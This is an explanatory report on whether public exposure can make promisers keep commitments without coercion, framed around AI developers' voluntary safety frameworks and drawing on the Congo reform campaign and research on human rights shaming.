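# Whether public disclosure can enforce commitments without coercion, from historical campaigns to AI developers

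## What the claim says and how publicity could make a promise hold

Enforcement by publicity means using public exposure to make a person, company or government keep a promise when no court, regulator or army can compel them to. Campaigners against forced labour, political repression, sweatshops and factory farming have relied on it for more than a century, often because they had little else. The idea has returned with artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, made many of their safety promises voluntarily. A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise pays no fine, but it may face critical news stories and lose customers and staff. Anyone deciding how far to trust such a promise needs to know whether these consequences are enough to make the company keep it.

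In this report, a commitment is a public promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the promiser kept it. "We will publish our test results on the day of release" is a commitment, while "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be one. Coercive enforcement means a penalty or order from a body with legal authority or force, such as a fine, an injunction, a trade sanction or military action. Publicity, or public disclosure, means anyone making a breach or failure known to people outside the organisation responsible, so a company's own admission counts as much as a leak. Naming and shaming is the narrower practice of publicly identifying a violator in order to make the violation more damaging to them.

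An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, or model card, is the report it publishes with a model, describing how the model was tested and its risks and safeguards. Roughly, the framework contains the promises, and the card is the first place an outsider looks for evidence that the company kept them.

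### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that publicity enforces promises has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, publicity is enough by itself. The violator fears disgrace or comes to accept the standard it broke, and nobody with power over it has to act. In the weak form, publicity works by giving people who can hurt the violator a reason to do so. Leverage is their ability to impose a loss, for example by leaving, refusing to buy, voting, suing or regulating.

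Under the weak form, a promise may hold without any coercion if the people with leverage are customers or employees. If they are judges or regulators, publicity has started a coercive process, and a success is little evidence of what happens where no such process exists. Real cases tend to mix the two. Ang, Brown and colleagues, in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, concluded that the threat of publication helped get Cambodian garment factories to obey labour law, but valuable trade quotas also depended on compliance. Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021), in *Compliance without coercion*, dispute the view that enforcement is necessary, which they describe as dominant among researchers who study whether states keep international commitments.

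The journalist E. D. Morel relied on exposure in his campaign against the Congo Free State. Bentham had made the case for it earlier in *On Publicity*, where he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and argued that a regular government should not operate by it. But he was writing about political assemblies, and some of the public could vote their members out.

The best-known slogan comes from the American lawyer Louis Brandeis. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," wrote Brandeis (1913) in *Other People's Money*. Out of context the line sounds like the strong claim, but his proposal relied on legal coercion to get the facts out. Investment bankers were taking large undisclosed commissions on the securities they sold, and Brandeis wanted the law to compel them to state the commission in "good, large type" in every notice that invited the investor to buy. He thought a British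 law had largely failed, partly because it required only that the figure be filed with a government office and partly because investors could waive it. Once informed, investors would "strike", as they seemed to have done in London that spring, when the public took only about 10 per cent of nine new issues worth some $136 million. Brandeis relied on this power to refuse to buy for leverage over the bankers and, with minor exceptions, did not think the law should fix their fees.

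The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the weak form its standard modern statement in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). In what they called the boomerang pattern, activists whose own government ignores them pass information to allies abroad, who persuade stronger governments or international bodies to press the target from outside. Part of the skill is to take usable information and "move it to where it will have the most impact", a phrase of theirs that *From Santiago to Seattle* (Boas 2000) repeats in a report of a lecture by Sikkink. An audience member at the lecture offered Chechnya as a case where this had failed. Ample information about abuses there was on the web, the audience member said, but Russian groups had not managed to link up with international ones, and no network could put effective pressure on foreign governments.

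The strong form also has some support. Kinzelbach and Lehmann's *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* describes a division among scholars over why governments respond to criticism. Some think only the consequences for the government matter, while others think governments can come to accept the norms they once violated. On one influential model, a repressive government first denies the abuse, then makes insincere tactical concessions, and under sustained pressure eventually internalises the rule, so that nobody needs to threaten it any longer. But the pressure in this model comes from domestic opponents and foreign states acting together, so publicity does not work alone for most of the process. Kinzelbach and Lehmann treat shaming as a deterrent that needs an audience, and as one of several tools, which include coercion.

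### From a breach to changed conduct

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for the ability to break into computer systems and to publish the results before release, then skips half the tests and releases a model anyway. Publicity can enforce the promise only if every one of several steps succeeds. First, someone must detect the breach, and perhaps only a few employees know about it. One of them has to publish it or tell somebody who will. Readers have to believe the story over the company's denial. The story has to reach an audience with leverage, such as large corporate customers, and that audience has to act in a way that harms the developer. Finally, the developer has to respond by running the tests rather than by publishing a vaguer report next time.

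The most useful research on the later steps concerns laws that require companies and public bodies to disclose facts about themselves. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight such American systems and described a cycle with six parts. A disclosure rule produces new information; users take it into account; they act differently; the discloser notices; the discloser responds. Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure*, call this a "complex chain reaction". Their main finding is that publishing information has little effect on its own. Users have to make it part of how they already make decisions, and disclosers then have to make users' reactions part of their own routines.

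Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Customers see the grade at the door, understand it at once and can go to another restaurant.

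Medical errors are much more serious. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that they killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year in hospitals, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Yet state laws requiring hospitals to disclose errors had proved ineffective when Fung and colleagues wrote. Telling an error from a bad outcome could take a long investigation, and few people were present when most errors happened. Patients could in theory put pressure on hospitals, but they mostly ignored hospital report cards and relied on advice from doctors, family and friends. Many had no real choice of hospital because of where they lived or what their insurance covered.

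The researchers concluded from cases like these that disclosure works only if users value the information, can understand it, and receive it at the time and place, and in the format, in which they make decisions. Even then, it can fail if users have few alternatives. Labels on hazardous substances at work changed little, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change the one they had.

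The same requirements apply to the organisation that discloses. It reacts to losing customers if it cares about them, can tell why they left, and can change in time. A carmaker that loses sales over a poor rollover rating may need three or four years to redesign the car. But some organisations act early. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their emissions were first published, because they could guess how people would react to the figures.

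Fung and colleagues also distinguish a system that has effects from one that is effective, which must significantly advance its purpose. Some of those manufacturers may have switched to unlisted and possibly more toxic chemicals, and others changed only their estimation methods. A campaign over a broken promise can fail in the same way if the company improves only what outsiders measure.

These findings may not carry over to voluntary promises, because the law required disclosure in every system studied. Governments can demand comparable figures at regular intervals, but journalists and campaigners have to work with what they find or what the company chooses to release.

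### When the threat of exposure is enough

Deterrence, in this context, means that a promiser keeps its word because it expects exposure of a breach to cost more than the breach gains. Let G be the gain from the breach, p the chance that the breach is published, q the chance that an audience then acts, and L the loss that the audience imposes. The threat of exposure deters when

p × q × L > G

In a hypothetical example, a company would save $100 million by skipping safety tests that it promised to run. An audience that learns of the breach acts one time in five (q = 0.2), and the company loses $600 million when the audience acts. If half of such breaches become public (p = 0.5), the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $600 million = $60 million. That is less than the company saves, so it gains by breaking the promise. If nine in ten become public, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × $600 million =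 $108 million, and the promise holds. The expected loss equals the saving when p is about 0.83.

Better detection can raise the expected loss only so far, though. Even if every breach became public, the expected loss in this example would be q × L = 120. If the gain were 150, the promise would hold only if the audience acted more often or imposed a larger loss, however good the reporting was. Koliev and colleagues think that reporting by international organisations improves compliance, but they also write that hard enforcement may still matter where incentives to renege are strong, which in the notation used here means where G is large.

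The values of p and q also tend to be lower than they look, because each depends on several things happening. A breach must be detected and published, and if each of those has a 70 per cent chance, p is 0.49. The audience must believe the story, include people with leverage, and decide to use that leverage. If each of these has a 60 per cent chance, q is about 0.22.

The strong claim can be expressed by adding a term to the same inequality. Suppose exposure itself does harm, by an amount S, whether or not anyone acts. The condition becomes p × (S + q × L) > G, and the strong claim is that p × S alone exceeds G. In the example, with p at 0.9 and nobody acting, S would have to be more than 111. A person who depends on a good reputation might well feel disgrace that keenly. It is harder to say how much disgrace harms a large company that loses no customers, staff or investors.

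This reasoning assumes that the promiser knows the true odds and calculates from them. Real managers don't know the odds, so their behaviour depends on what they believe p and q to be. After watching a rival suffer a scandal, a company may keep promises that the true odds would not protect. If it has never been caught, it may underestimate the odds and break promises that the true odds should protect.

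### Correction and withdrawal

Correction means ending or repairing a breach after its exposure. It depends on how much further loss a repair would avert, compared with what the violator would give up to make it. Because the breach is already public, p no longer matters, and neither does any gain the violator has already made.

If the story comes out that the company at p = 0.5 broke its promise, the company faces a one-in-five chance that its customers' reaction will cost it 600, an expected loss of 120, unless it now runs the missing tests. If running them late costs 80, the company will run them. If it costs 150, the company will leave them undone and put up with the criticism. Publicity that failed to deter a breach can therefore still get it repaired, so a long record of prompt repairs is not evidence that the fear of exposure prevents breaches. Some breaches can't be repaired, such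 as releasing a model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Withdrawal means weakening or cancelling a promise instead of keeping or breaking it. This has a price too, in bad press and lost trust, but the price may be modest, particularly if the company announces the change quietly or can point to rivals who promised less. Say that it is 70 in the running example. The company then compares three costs:

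| What the company does | Cost if p = 0.5 | Cost if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 100 | 100 |
| Breaks it and hopes | 60 | 108 |
| Withdraws it openly | 70 | 70 |

At p = 0.5 the cheapest course is to break the promise. At p = 0.9 it is to withdraw it. Better detection has put an end to the breach, but the tests still do not happen, and an observer who counted only broken promises would record an improvement. For the promise to survive, G has to be smaller than the cost of withdrawal as well as smaller than p × q × L. (The company could also reword the promise so loosely that nobody can say whether it kept it. In the terms used here it would then have no commitment left to breach.)

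### Reputation among people who rarely meet

Much of the loss L is usually lost future business. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) analyses how far the threat of that loss can replace enforcement by a state, using the case of medieval merchants who dealt with strangers from distant towns at the Champagne fairs, the great international markets of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Two merchants who trade every month have a reason to deal honestly, because cheating would put their future trade at risk. Merchants who may never meet again don't have that reason, but their community can supply one if its members know who has cheated and refuse to deal with him.

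They modelled each trade as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. An honest trade is worth 1 to each side, and cheating an honest partner is worth more than 1. If traders learn nothing about their partners' pasts and never meet the same partner twice, everybody cheats every time. If they know how a partner behaved before, honesty can hold even among people who meet only once, as long as each expects to keep trading often enough with somebody.

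Keeping everyone informed about everyone would cost too much in a large community, so the model adds a judge who cannot seize anything. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has unpaid judgments. A cheated trader can complain, at further cost, and the judge may award damages. Payment is voluntary, but an unpaid judgment stays on the record, and from then on nobody will deal honestly with the trader who owes it.

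In one of the numerical cases, cheating brings in 7 where honest trade brings in 1, a gain of 6. The fee takes a third of the profit on each honest trade, leaving two thirds. If a trader values each trade at nine tenths of the one before it, his future trades are together worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, which is just enough to keep him honest. If he values future trades any less, the system breaks down.

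Besides the shortage of information, the judge solves a problem of incentives. A trader who boycotts a cheat may give up a profitable deal, and a victim who documents his loss goes to some trouble for the benefit of others. In the model, only a trader who paid for the inquiry may complain later, so self-interest leads him to stay informed. Most publicity campaigns have no such device. A customer who drops a supplier over a broken promise bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else.

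The historical evidence undermines this example. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined it and found extensive public courts. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of them. Special fair-wardens, first recorded in 1174, came to hold a continual court during each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The model still proves that reputation could enforce contracts under stated conditions, but the fairs do not show that it did.

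### What silence ought to mean

So far, someone else has had to uncover the breach, but economic theory offers a reason to think that companies might reveal it themselves. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose four sellers have products worth 100, 75, 50 and 25, and buyers cannot tell them apart. If no seller discloses anything, buyers will pay the average, 62.5. The sellers with products worth 100 and 75 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent seller has one of the other two products, and they offer 37.5. The seller whose product is worth 50 then proves its quality too. That leaves only the seller whose product is worth 25, which buyers can identify by its silence.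 By the same reasoning, a company that had kept its promise would always show the evidence, and outsiders could assume that any company that showed none had broken its promise.

In practice, many organisations stay silent and suffer little for it, and American hospitals fought a proposal in 2000 to make them report serious errors. The argument holds only if sellers can easily prove what they disclose and cannot lie. Buyers must also notice when information is missing, which the patients who ignored hospital report cards did not do, and they must be sure that the seller has the information.

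That last condition matters a lot for safety tests. Suppose that a product passes a test half the time, that buyers value a pass at 100 and a failure at 0, and that only half of all sellers have run the test. Sellers whose products passed will publish the result. The untested half of the market, whose products are worth 50 on average, will stay silent, as will the quarter whose products failed. Buyers will therefore value a silent seller's product at (0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75, or about 33. A seller with a failed test gets about 33 by staying silent and 0 by disclosing the result. If nine in ten sellers had run the test, buyers would value a silent seller's product at only about 9.

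A rule that sellers must publish their test results does not quite solve this, because it gives them a reason not to test. Under that rule, buyers can take silence to mean that there was no test, and value the product at 50. A tested product is also worth 50 on average, so a seller who pays for a test gains nothing from it on average.

A commitment to run named tests and publish the results by a fixed date deals with both difficulties. If a developer has promised to publish a system card covering certain tests on the day of release, and the card or one of the tests is missing, the omission itself breaks the promise, so nobody has to infer anything from it. Outsiders may still be unable to tell from the card whether the company ran the tests properly.

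## The campaign against the Congo Free State, 1890s to 1913

From 1885 to 1908 King Leopold II of Belgium personally ruled the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa over which the Belgian parliament had no control. His officials, and the companies to which he granted concessions, forced Congolese villagers to gather wild rubber. Armed guards enforced this by taking hostages and by flogging and killing people. Campaigners in Britain and the United States publicised these abuses for years, and Leopold eventually lost the territory. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to exposure, because several governments and a parliament acted between the first revelations and the last reforms.

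### Promises with nobody to enforce them

Leopold obtained the Congo partly by making promises. In the early 1880s, to stop Britain from recognising Portugal's claim to the mouth of the river, he offered British merchants free trade and Protestant societies support for missionaries of every denomination (Echenberg 1964, *The British Attitude Towards the Congo Question*). The powers then wrote similar undertakings into the *General Act of the Conference of Berlin Concerning the Congo*, signed in February 1885. Whoever held sovereignty in the Congo basin was to grant no monopoly or privilege in trade, watch over the survival and welfare of the indigenous population, and work to suppress slavery.

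An outsider could check whether the ban on monopolies was being kept, but the duty to "watch over" a population was much vaguer. The signatories planned an international commission, but it was to supervise these principles only where no power was sovereign. Elsewhere, governments in dispute could ask for its help if they agreed to do so. They had to try mediation before going to war with one another, but arbitration was optional. So nobody had the job of inspecting Leopold's rule, and no court could penalise him.

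His incentives soon worsened. Plasman and Thewissen, in *The Three Lives of the Casement Report*, write that he began without import duties, ran up debts and came close to bankruptcy. He then turned to rubber and ivory, and used soldiers to make sure villages delivered them. By his own government's figures, exports rose fivefold between 1895 and 1902.

George Washington Williams, an American, attacked Leopold's system in 1890, and in 1895 *The Times* and other newspapers carried reports of abuse. Leopold promised reforms, and his reputation survived. Pavlakis, in *British Humanitarianism and the Congo Reform Movement, 1896-1913*, concludes that the controversy "by itself, proved insufficient to prompt changes". Critics had complained privately and publicly, in friendly and hostile terms, but the regime had changed nothing of substance. On this account, reform needed several governments acting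 together, British forces acting alone, or Belgian politicians to exercise power, and each of these required the British government to take a strong stand.

E. D. Morel, the campaign's leading figure, reached the same view at the time. He relied on the weak form of the claim, writing that the system could be stopped only "by publicity and popular pressure upon the Governments", which would force the question into diplomacy.

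### How the campaigners made their evidence

Morel found his first evidence in shipping while working as a clerk in the Liverpool firm of Sir Alfred Jones, a business partner of Leopold's. Ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory, but they went out carrying guns, chains and explosives rather than goods to pay the Congolese for these products. Morel inferred that the people gathering the rubber were being forced to do it.

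Protestant missionaries could report what happened in the villages, which the cargoes could not show. Many kept quiet at first, but the Dublin Review of Books' *Too Dark Altogether* (2018) describes how they gradually began to speak out and how photographs by one of them, Alice Harris, shaped public feeling. When Leopold's spokesmen denied that anyone took hostages, Morel reprinted a rubber company's blank form for listing "natives under bodily detention", with columns for each person's name, village and reason for arrest. According to The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold's Congo*, he also published a management order on feeding the hostages.

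In May 1903 the House of Commons adopted a motion on the Congo from the Liberal MP Herbert Samuel. He argued that Britain could intervene because the powers had created the state by common consent and entrusted it to one individual (Hansard, *Congo Free State*). That August the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, put the allegations to the other powers. His *Dispatch of Lord Lansdowne to the signatories of the Berlin Act* (1903) repeated the charge that Leopold's administration used a system of forced labour "differing only in name from slavery".

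By then the British consul, Roger Casement, was travelling through the rubber districts. He set out in June 1903, returned to the lower river in September, and finished his report in December. Parliament received it on 11 February 1904 (Hansard, 1904). Casement described forced labour for the concession companies, crushing taxes, and districts that had lost much of their population. Plasman and Thewissen call the report balanced because he also gave credit for improvements such as new infrastructure.

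*Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (Casement, 1904) opens with a letter from Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain. He had travelled up the Nile along part of the Congo's border and seen many villages on the British-ruled bank and islands, but none on Leopold's side. He concluded that people were fleeing Leopold's soldiers. Cromer had reason to flatter British rule, and he had seen only the riverbank, but his observation did not depend on victims' testimony.

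One case in Casement's report depended on the victim's word. A boy named Epondo, who had lost his left hand, said that a company guard had cut it off. Later investigators rejected the story, and pro-Leopold newspapers attributed the injury to a hunting accident. Defenders of the regime used the mistake to cast doubt on everything else Casement had found.

### Reaching an audience

Casement and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association in March 1904. It drew on the Protestant churches, which already had halls and congregations all over Britain. Speakers showed lantern slides (projected photographs) of mutilated people to audiences of hundreds and sometimes thousands. Morel produced many pamphlets, articles and books. A few rich supporters, including the chocolate manufacturer William Cadbury, kept the organisation solvent.

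The American association was much weaker. Clay (2019), in *The Congo Reform Association and the beginning of Transnational Humanitarianism, 1904-1913*, estimates that it had about 1,500 members by April 1906. It had spent roughly $10,000 and raised $6,000. Mark Twain wrote a satire, *King Leopold's Soliloquy*, for the cause, but the association took months to publish it, and he withdrew from the campaign soon afterwards. The association did better in early 1906, when Alice Harris and her husband John toured American cities with their slides. They claimed to have held nearly 200 meetings in about two months, though Clay doubts that figure.

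### Denial, and an inquiry that went wrong for Leopold

Leopold's government answered Lansdowne in September 1903. It agreed that Africans deserved humane treatment and that trade should be free, but denied any systematic cruelty. It also argued that free trade did not limit an owner's rights. The state claimed all "vacant" land, so in its view the rubber growing there was its own property and the ban on monopolies did not apply. That ban was the easiest of the Berlin promises to check, yet even it was open to argument once the state could choose how to read it. The government added that the Berlin Act gave no signatory a right to intervene in another's internal affairs.

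Leopold also encouraged the creation of a federation to defend Belgian interests abroad. His own administration wrote its journal, *La Vérité sur le Congo* ("The Truth about the Congo"). A decree of October 1903 limited compulsory labour to about 40 hours a month, which did little to quiet critics who doubted that officials would obey it. Jones, Leopold's consul in Liverpool, hired people for counter-investigations. One of them, Lord Mountmorres, blamed greedy companies and cleared the state.

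The counter-campaign against the Congo reformers worked well in Belgium. Plasman and Thewissen compared four Belgian newspapers and found that three dismissed Casement's report as an exaggeration or as a British plot to seize a colony that had become profitable. Only the socialist *Le Peuple* took his side. Georges Lorand, a Liberal deputy who criticised the regime, complained that anyone who raised the subject was accused of treason or of working for the merchants of Liverpool.

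Leopold then damaged his own position by agreeing to an investigation. In its official reply to Casement in March 1904, his government suggested an investigation of its own, and the Foreign Office pressed for an international one. Leopold sent a Belgian, an Italian and a Swiss commissioner, who took evidence in the Congo from October 1904 to February 1905. Casement and Morel expected little from them because all three had some connection to the king. Morel therefore asked missionaries to send him copies of their testimony, and his association published it shortly before the official report appeared, so an edited summary could no longer hide what the witnesses had told the commissioners.

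The commissioners confirmed the central charges. Few Belgians read their report at first, since it came out in the Congo state's official journal in the autumn of 1905. But in 1906 two Belgians, the Liberal professor Félicien Cattier and the Jesuit Arthur Vermeersch, brought its findings to a wider public. Vermeersch's book made it harder for Catholics to dismiss the criticism as a Protestant attack. When the Belgian parliament reopened the Congo question in February 1906, its members based their arguments on Cattier and the commission. They rarely mentioned Morel or Casement, the British consul who had persuaded few Belgians with much the same facts.

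### From American petitions to diplomatic pressure

The American government had even less legal standing than the British one, because it had never ratified the Berlin Act. In February 1906 the secretary of state, Elihu Root, wrote that the United States had no treaty right to interfere. The reformers disputed this in the press and organised petitions, letters and telegrams. President Theodore Roosevelt had some private sympathy for them but thought he could not back up a threat, and he told Andrew Carnegie that he would not "bluff when I cannot make good".

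The policy changed in stages. Congress created the post of consul-general in the Congo that summer, which gave Washington its own source of information. In November the administration indicated that it would cooperate with Britain. In December the *New York American* revealed that Leopold had been paying a lobbyist, Henry Kowalsky, 100,000 francs a year to prevent hostile resolutions in Congress, and that Kowalsky had bribed an employee of the Senate's foreign relations committee. The next day Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced a resolution supporting presidential action, and the Senate passed an amended version in February 1907.

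Clay and Pavlakis disagree about how much the scandal mattered. Pavlakis dates the shift in American policy to the exposé, while Clay sees a gradual change over the whole of 1906. The November announcement fits Clay's account better. The scandal probably made it easier for the administration to defend a decision it had already taken.

Neither the British nor the American government was ready to use force. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, feared that a quarrel would push Belgium towards Germany, and that France would claim its right of first refusal over the territory. He preferred what diplomats called the Belgian solution, in which Belgium would take over the Congo from its king. In April 1908 Elihu Root, the American secretary of state, wrote that the two governments had "only moral pressure" at their disposal, and that applying it in public would be disastrous because Belgians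 would resent foreign interference. Public agitation had led the governments to act, but they conducted much of their diplomacy through private notes.

### Annexation and the wait for recognition

Leopold resisted, but on 28 November 1907 he approved a treaty of cession, according to the history *Europe and Africa*. The Congo Free State became the Belgian Congo on 15 November 1908, and Leopold received compensation worth millions of francs. Grey had written privately that even taking the Congo from him without compensation "would be less than justice", since he would still keep his past profits. The outcome was a weak deterrent to future rulers.

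Belgium declined to give assurances in advance about a colony it did not yet own. Britain and the United States therefore withheld formal recognition of the annexation until they could see reform. France and Germany recognised it, each wary of driving Belgium towards the other. British recognition still had some value in Brussels, because Belgium was a small neutral country and two of its leading Catholic newspapers had already reminded readers that Britain was its protector in Europe.

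The campaign continued, and in November 1909 it filled the Albert Hall in London, which held 10,000 people. Belgium announced that it would open the colony to free trade district by district between July 1910 and July 1912, and British consuls travelled through the districts to check. They found little systematic abuse in the districts already opened, but in two that were not due to open until 1912, officials were stepping up rubber production and forcing people to strip the forests to meet their taxes.

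Grey answered in March 1911 that Britain would not recognise the annexation while rubber taxes persisted anywhere in the Congo. The Belgian colonial minister cited a shortage of trained officials, though the British minister in Brussels suspected him of wanting the revenue. Generally favourable reports on the last districts reached London in late 1912 and early 1913. The Congo Reform Association dissolved itself on 21 June 1913, and Britain recognised the annexation six days later.

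### How much of this was publicity?

Echenberg gives public opinion most of the credit for British policy, particularly after 1908. The historian Mary Thomas had argued that Britain recognised the annexation because it needed Belgian goodwill as war approached. Echenberg objects that the timing is wrong. When France was urging recognition in 1912, the Foreign Office replied that reform had to reach the whole colony first. Liberal politicians trusted Morel, and Grey could not risk splitting his party. Morel wrote that some 250 Liberal MPs had promised in 1909 to vote against their own government unless Grey insisted on reform. This is Morel's own account, published ten years afterwards, but Grey did hold out for years despite strategic reasons to settle.

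Clay is more sceptical of the reformers' influence. He argues that the balance of power in Europe shaped British and American policy more than the reformers did, and that both governments also wanted access to the Congo's trade. British merchants who resented Leopold's monopolies had their own reasons to support reform. These interests make the Congo an easier case for enforcement through disclosure than one in which a broken promise harms only its victims.

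Belgian politics supplied the legal means for annexation. Leopold had made Belgium his heir in 1890, and from 1901 its parliament could have started annexation at any time. It showed little interest until 1906, so having this power does not explain why Belgium finally used it. The commission's report explains much more of the decision, and Leopold appointed the commission because of Casement. Ewans, in *Belgian colonialism*, describes a reluctant annexation amid prolonged British and American pressure. Echenberg doubts that the Belgian reformers could have beaten the vested interests without British support, but admits that this is conjecture.

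Leopold died in December 1909, however, 13 months after the transfer. Belgium was his heir, so it might have taken over the Congo at about that time anyway. The campaign may therefore have affected how Belgium governed the colony more than whether Belgium acquired it. The evidence for outside pressure on Belgian rule is also better, because Britain set a condition, sent inspectors, and withheld something Belgium wanted until they were satisfied.

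In Pavlakis's explanation, which fits most of these findings, campaigners used public opinion to move the British and American governments, which gave Belgian reformers room to act. Nobody fined Leopold or sent an army, but ending his rule took two governments and a parliament with the legal power to replace him. The case therefore does not support the strong claim that exposure is enough by itself.

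### What changed for the Congolese

Pavlakis judges that the movement made a material difference to people's lives. By 1913, British consuls no longer found taxes excessive, and the Congolese could cultivate the land. Three of the large rubber companies had agreed in 1911 to surrender most of their concessions. According to EBSCO's historical summary, the worst abuses declined, but economic exploitation and political repression continued in a milder form.

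Most of the reformers accepted colonial rule and only wanted Belgium to meet what they regarded as a decent European standard. Belgium still claimed to own the land and treated the right to trade in its produce as a gift, and Morel feared it could take that right back. When his association closed, companies still dominated about a sixth of the colony. A few members wanted to carry on until Belgium gave full legal recognition to communal and tribal land rights, but the majority outvoted them. Over the next half-century Belgium gave the colony very little financial aid. Echenberg lists higher education, trade unions and even a limited vote among the things the Congolese continued to lack.

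## Public criticism of governments over human and labour rights

The Congo campaign had one target, so it can't show how often exposure works. Human rights provide much more evidence. Most governments have ratified treaties against torture and political imprisonment, and most could break them without facing a fine or an order from a foreign court. Rights groups, news media and United Nations bodies publish thousands of documents about breaches, and political scientists have used these to test whether governments behave better after public criticism.

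### Abuse in the years after criticism

Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), ran the first worldwide statistical test, on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted Amnesty International's press releases and background reports on each country, and the articles in *The Economist* and *Newsweek* that mentioned human rights there. She also recorded whether the UN Commission on Human Rights had passed a resolution condemning the country. Her main index is the number of these three sources (Amnesty, the two magazines and the UN) that criticised a country in a given year.

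She measured abuse in two ways. "Political terror" means killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, on a scale from 0 to 8 that researchers derived from the US State Department's annual reports. Violations of political rights, such as rigged elections and bans on opposition parties, run from 0 to 6 on a scale from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries. Her basic model has this form:

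abuse this year = b × abuse in earlier years + c × criticism last year + other factors

The other factors include income, population, democracy and war. If c is positive, countries that drew more criticism had more abuse the following year than countries with similar records and circumstances. She estimated c as follows for the combined index:

| Type of abuse | Scale | Change for each additional source of criticism |
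|---|---|---|
| All political terror | 0 to 8 | +0.055 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Torture | 0 to 2 | +0.047 (p = 0.006) |
| Disappearances | 0 to 2 | +0.029 (p = 0.017) |
| Violations of political rights | 0 to 6 | −0.019 (not distinguishable from zero) |

(The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if criticism and abuse were unrelated.)

These estimates are small. A country criticised by all three sources would score about 0.14 points worse for torture, on a two-point scale, than a country criticised by none. For Amnesty alone, the estimate for terror is positive and statistically significant, but going from no Amnesty documents to the largest number in the data raises the following year's terror score by only about 0.1 points on the eight-point scale.

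Hafner-Burton concludes that governments often improve political rights after criticism. Her estimate for the first year after criticism hardly supports this, but the estimate for three years after gives it more support (−0.070, p = 0.045). Terror did not clearly fall at any interval she tested, and after five years it was about 0.2 points higher. The data therefore give some reason to think that criticism helps with elections, but no reason to think that it reduces violence. It is harder to tell whether criticism increases violence.

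In her data, criticism did not work better on governments that had ratified the relevant treaty, as it should if a signed promise gives critics something to hold a government to. Political rights improved after criticism in countries that had not ratified, but hardly changed in those that had. After criticism, parties to the UN Convention against Torture killed more of their citizens than non-parties did. Democracies did no better than other countries.

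### Why elections may improve while torture continues

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. The first is capacity. A government can pass an electoral law or hold a vote if it decides to, but police officers and prison guards often work with little supervision from the capital, and militias often work with none. The second is substitution. A ruler gives up one abuse and relies more on another, for example by allowing an election that foreigners have demanded and then having his opponents beaten to avoid losing it.

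She finds both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha seized power in 1993, and his government drew worldwide condemnation, particularly after it hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists in 1995. Abacha held local elections and made a few other concessions while his forces terrorised voters to keep them from the polls. He also released a book and a video, *Not in Our Character*, that blamed foreign propaganda for Nigeria's reputation. After his death an elected president, Olusegun Obasanjo, opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior officers. Political rights improved greatly, but within a few months of the transition almost 1,000 people died in ethnic and local fighting that Obasanjo apparently wanted to stop but couldn't.

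Hafner-Burton's statistics do not prove substitution, because she estimated terror and political rights separately. The governments that held better elections need not be the ones that tortured more, and she says the data cannot distinguish strategy from incapacity. But the idea fits the inequality p × q × L > G. A ruler who stays in office through violence has an enormous gain, G, from continuing it, and few audiences can impose a matching loss, L. He gives up much less by holding an election that he expects to control.

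Murdie and Peksen (2015), in *Women's rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women's rights*, found that criticism by women's rights groups was likely to improve women's economic and social rights but had no discernible effect on their political rights. This looks like the reverse of Hafner-Burton's result, since political rights were where she saw progress. In both studies, though, governments seem to give way where it threatens their power least, and staging an election may threaten it as little as passing a law on women's employment.

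### Critics choose their targets

All such comparisons face a selection problem. Critics choose which governments to criticise, so those governments already differ from the rest before the criticism begins.

Suppose two governments both score 4 on the terror scale. One faces a disputed election, and without criticism its score would rise to 6. Rights groups anticipate this and publicise its abuses, which holds the score to 5. The other government has a quiet year, attracts no criticism and stays at 4. Abuse rose only under the criticised government, so a simple comparison suggests that criticism did harm, even though it prevented a larger rise. A comparison can also make criticism look more effective than it is. If critics speak out when abuse is at its worst, abuse will often fall afterwards for unrelated reasons.

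Adjusting for past abuse helps only partly, because critics also respond to many other things. Eleven countries had the worst possible terror score in 2000, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among the ten countries Amnesty published most about. The United States and the United Kingdom were also in the top ten. Amnesty tends to write more about powerful countries and about those whose abuses Western governments support, for example with military aid.

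Hafner-Burton tried to get around this with instrumental variables, factors that affect how much criticism a country receives but should not directly affect its abuses. For terror, she used the size of the armed forces and the share of UN votes that a country missed. She found in her own tests that these were too weak to rely on, and a government can also use a large army directly for repression. She accepts that the countries in her data might have used even more terror without the criticism.

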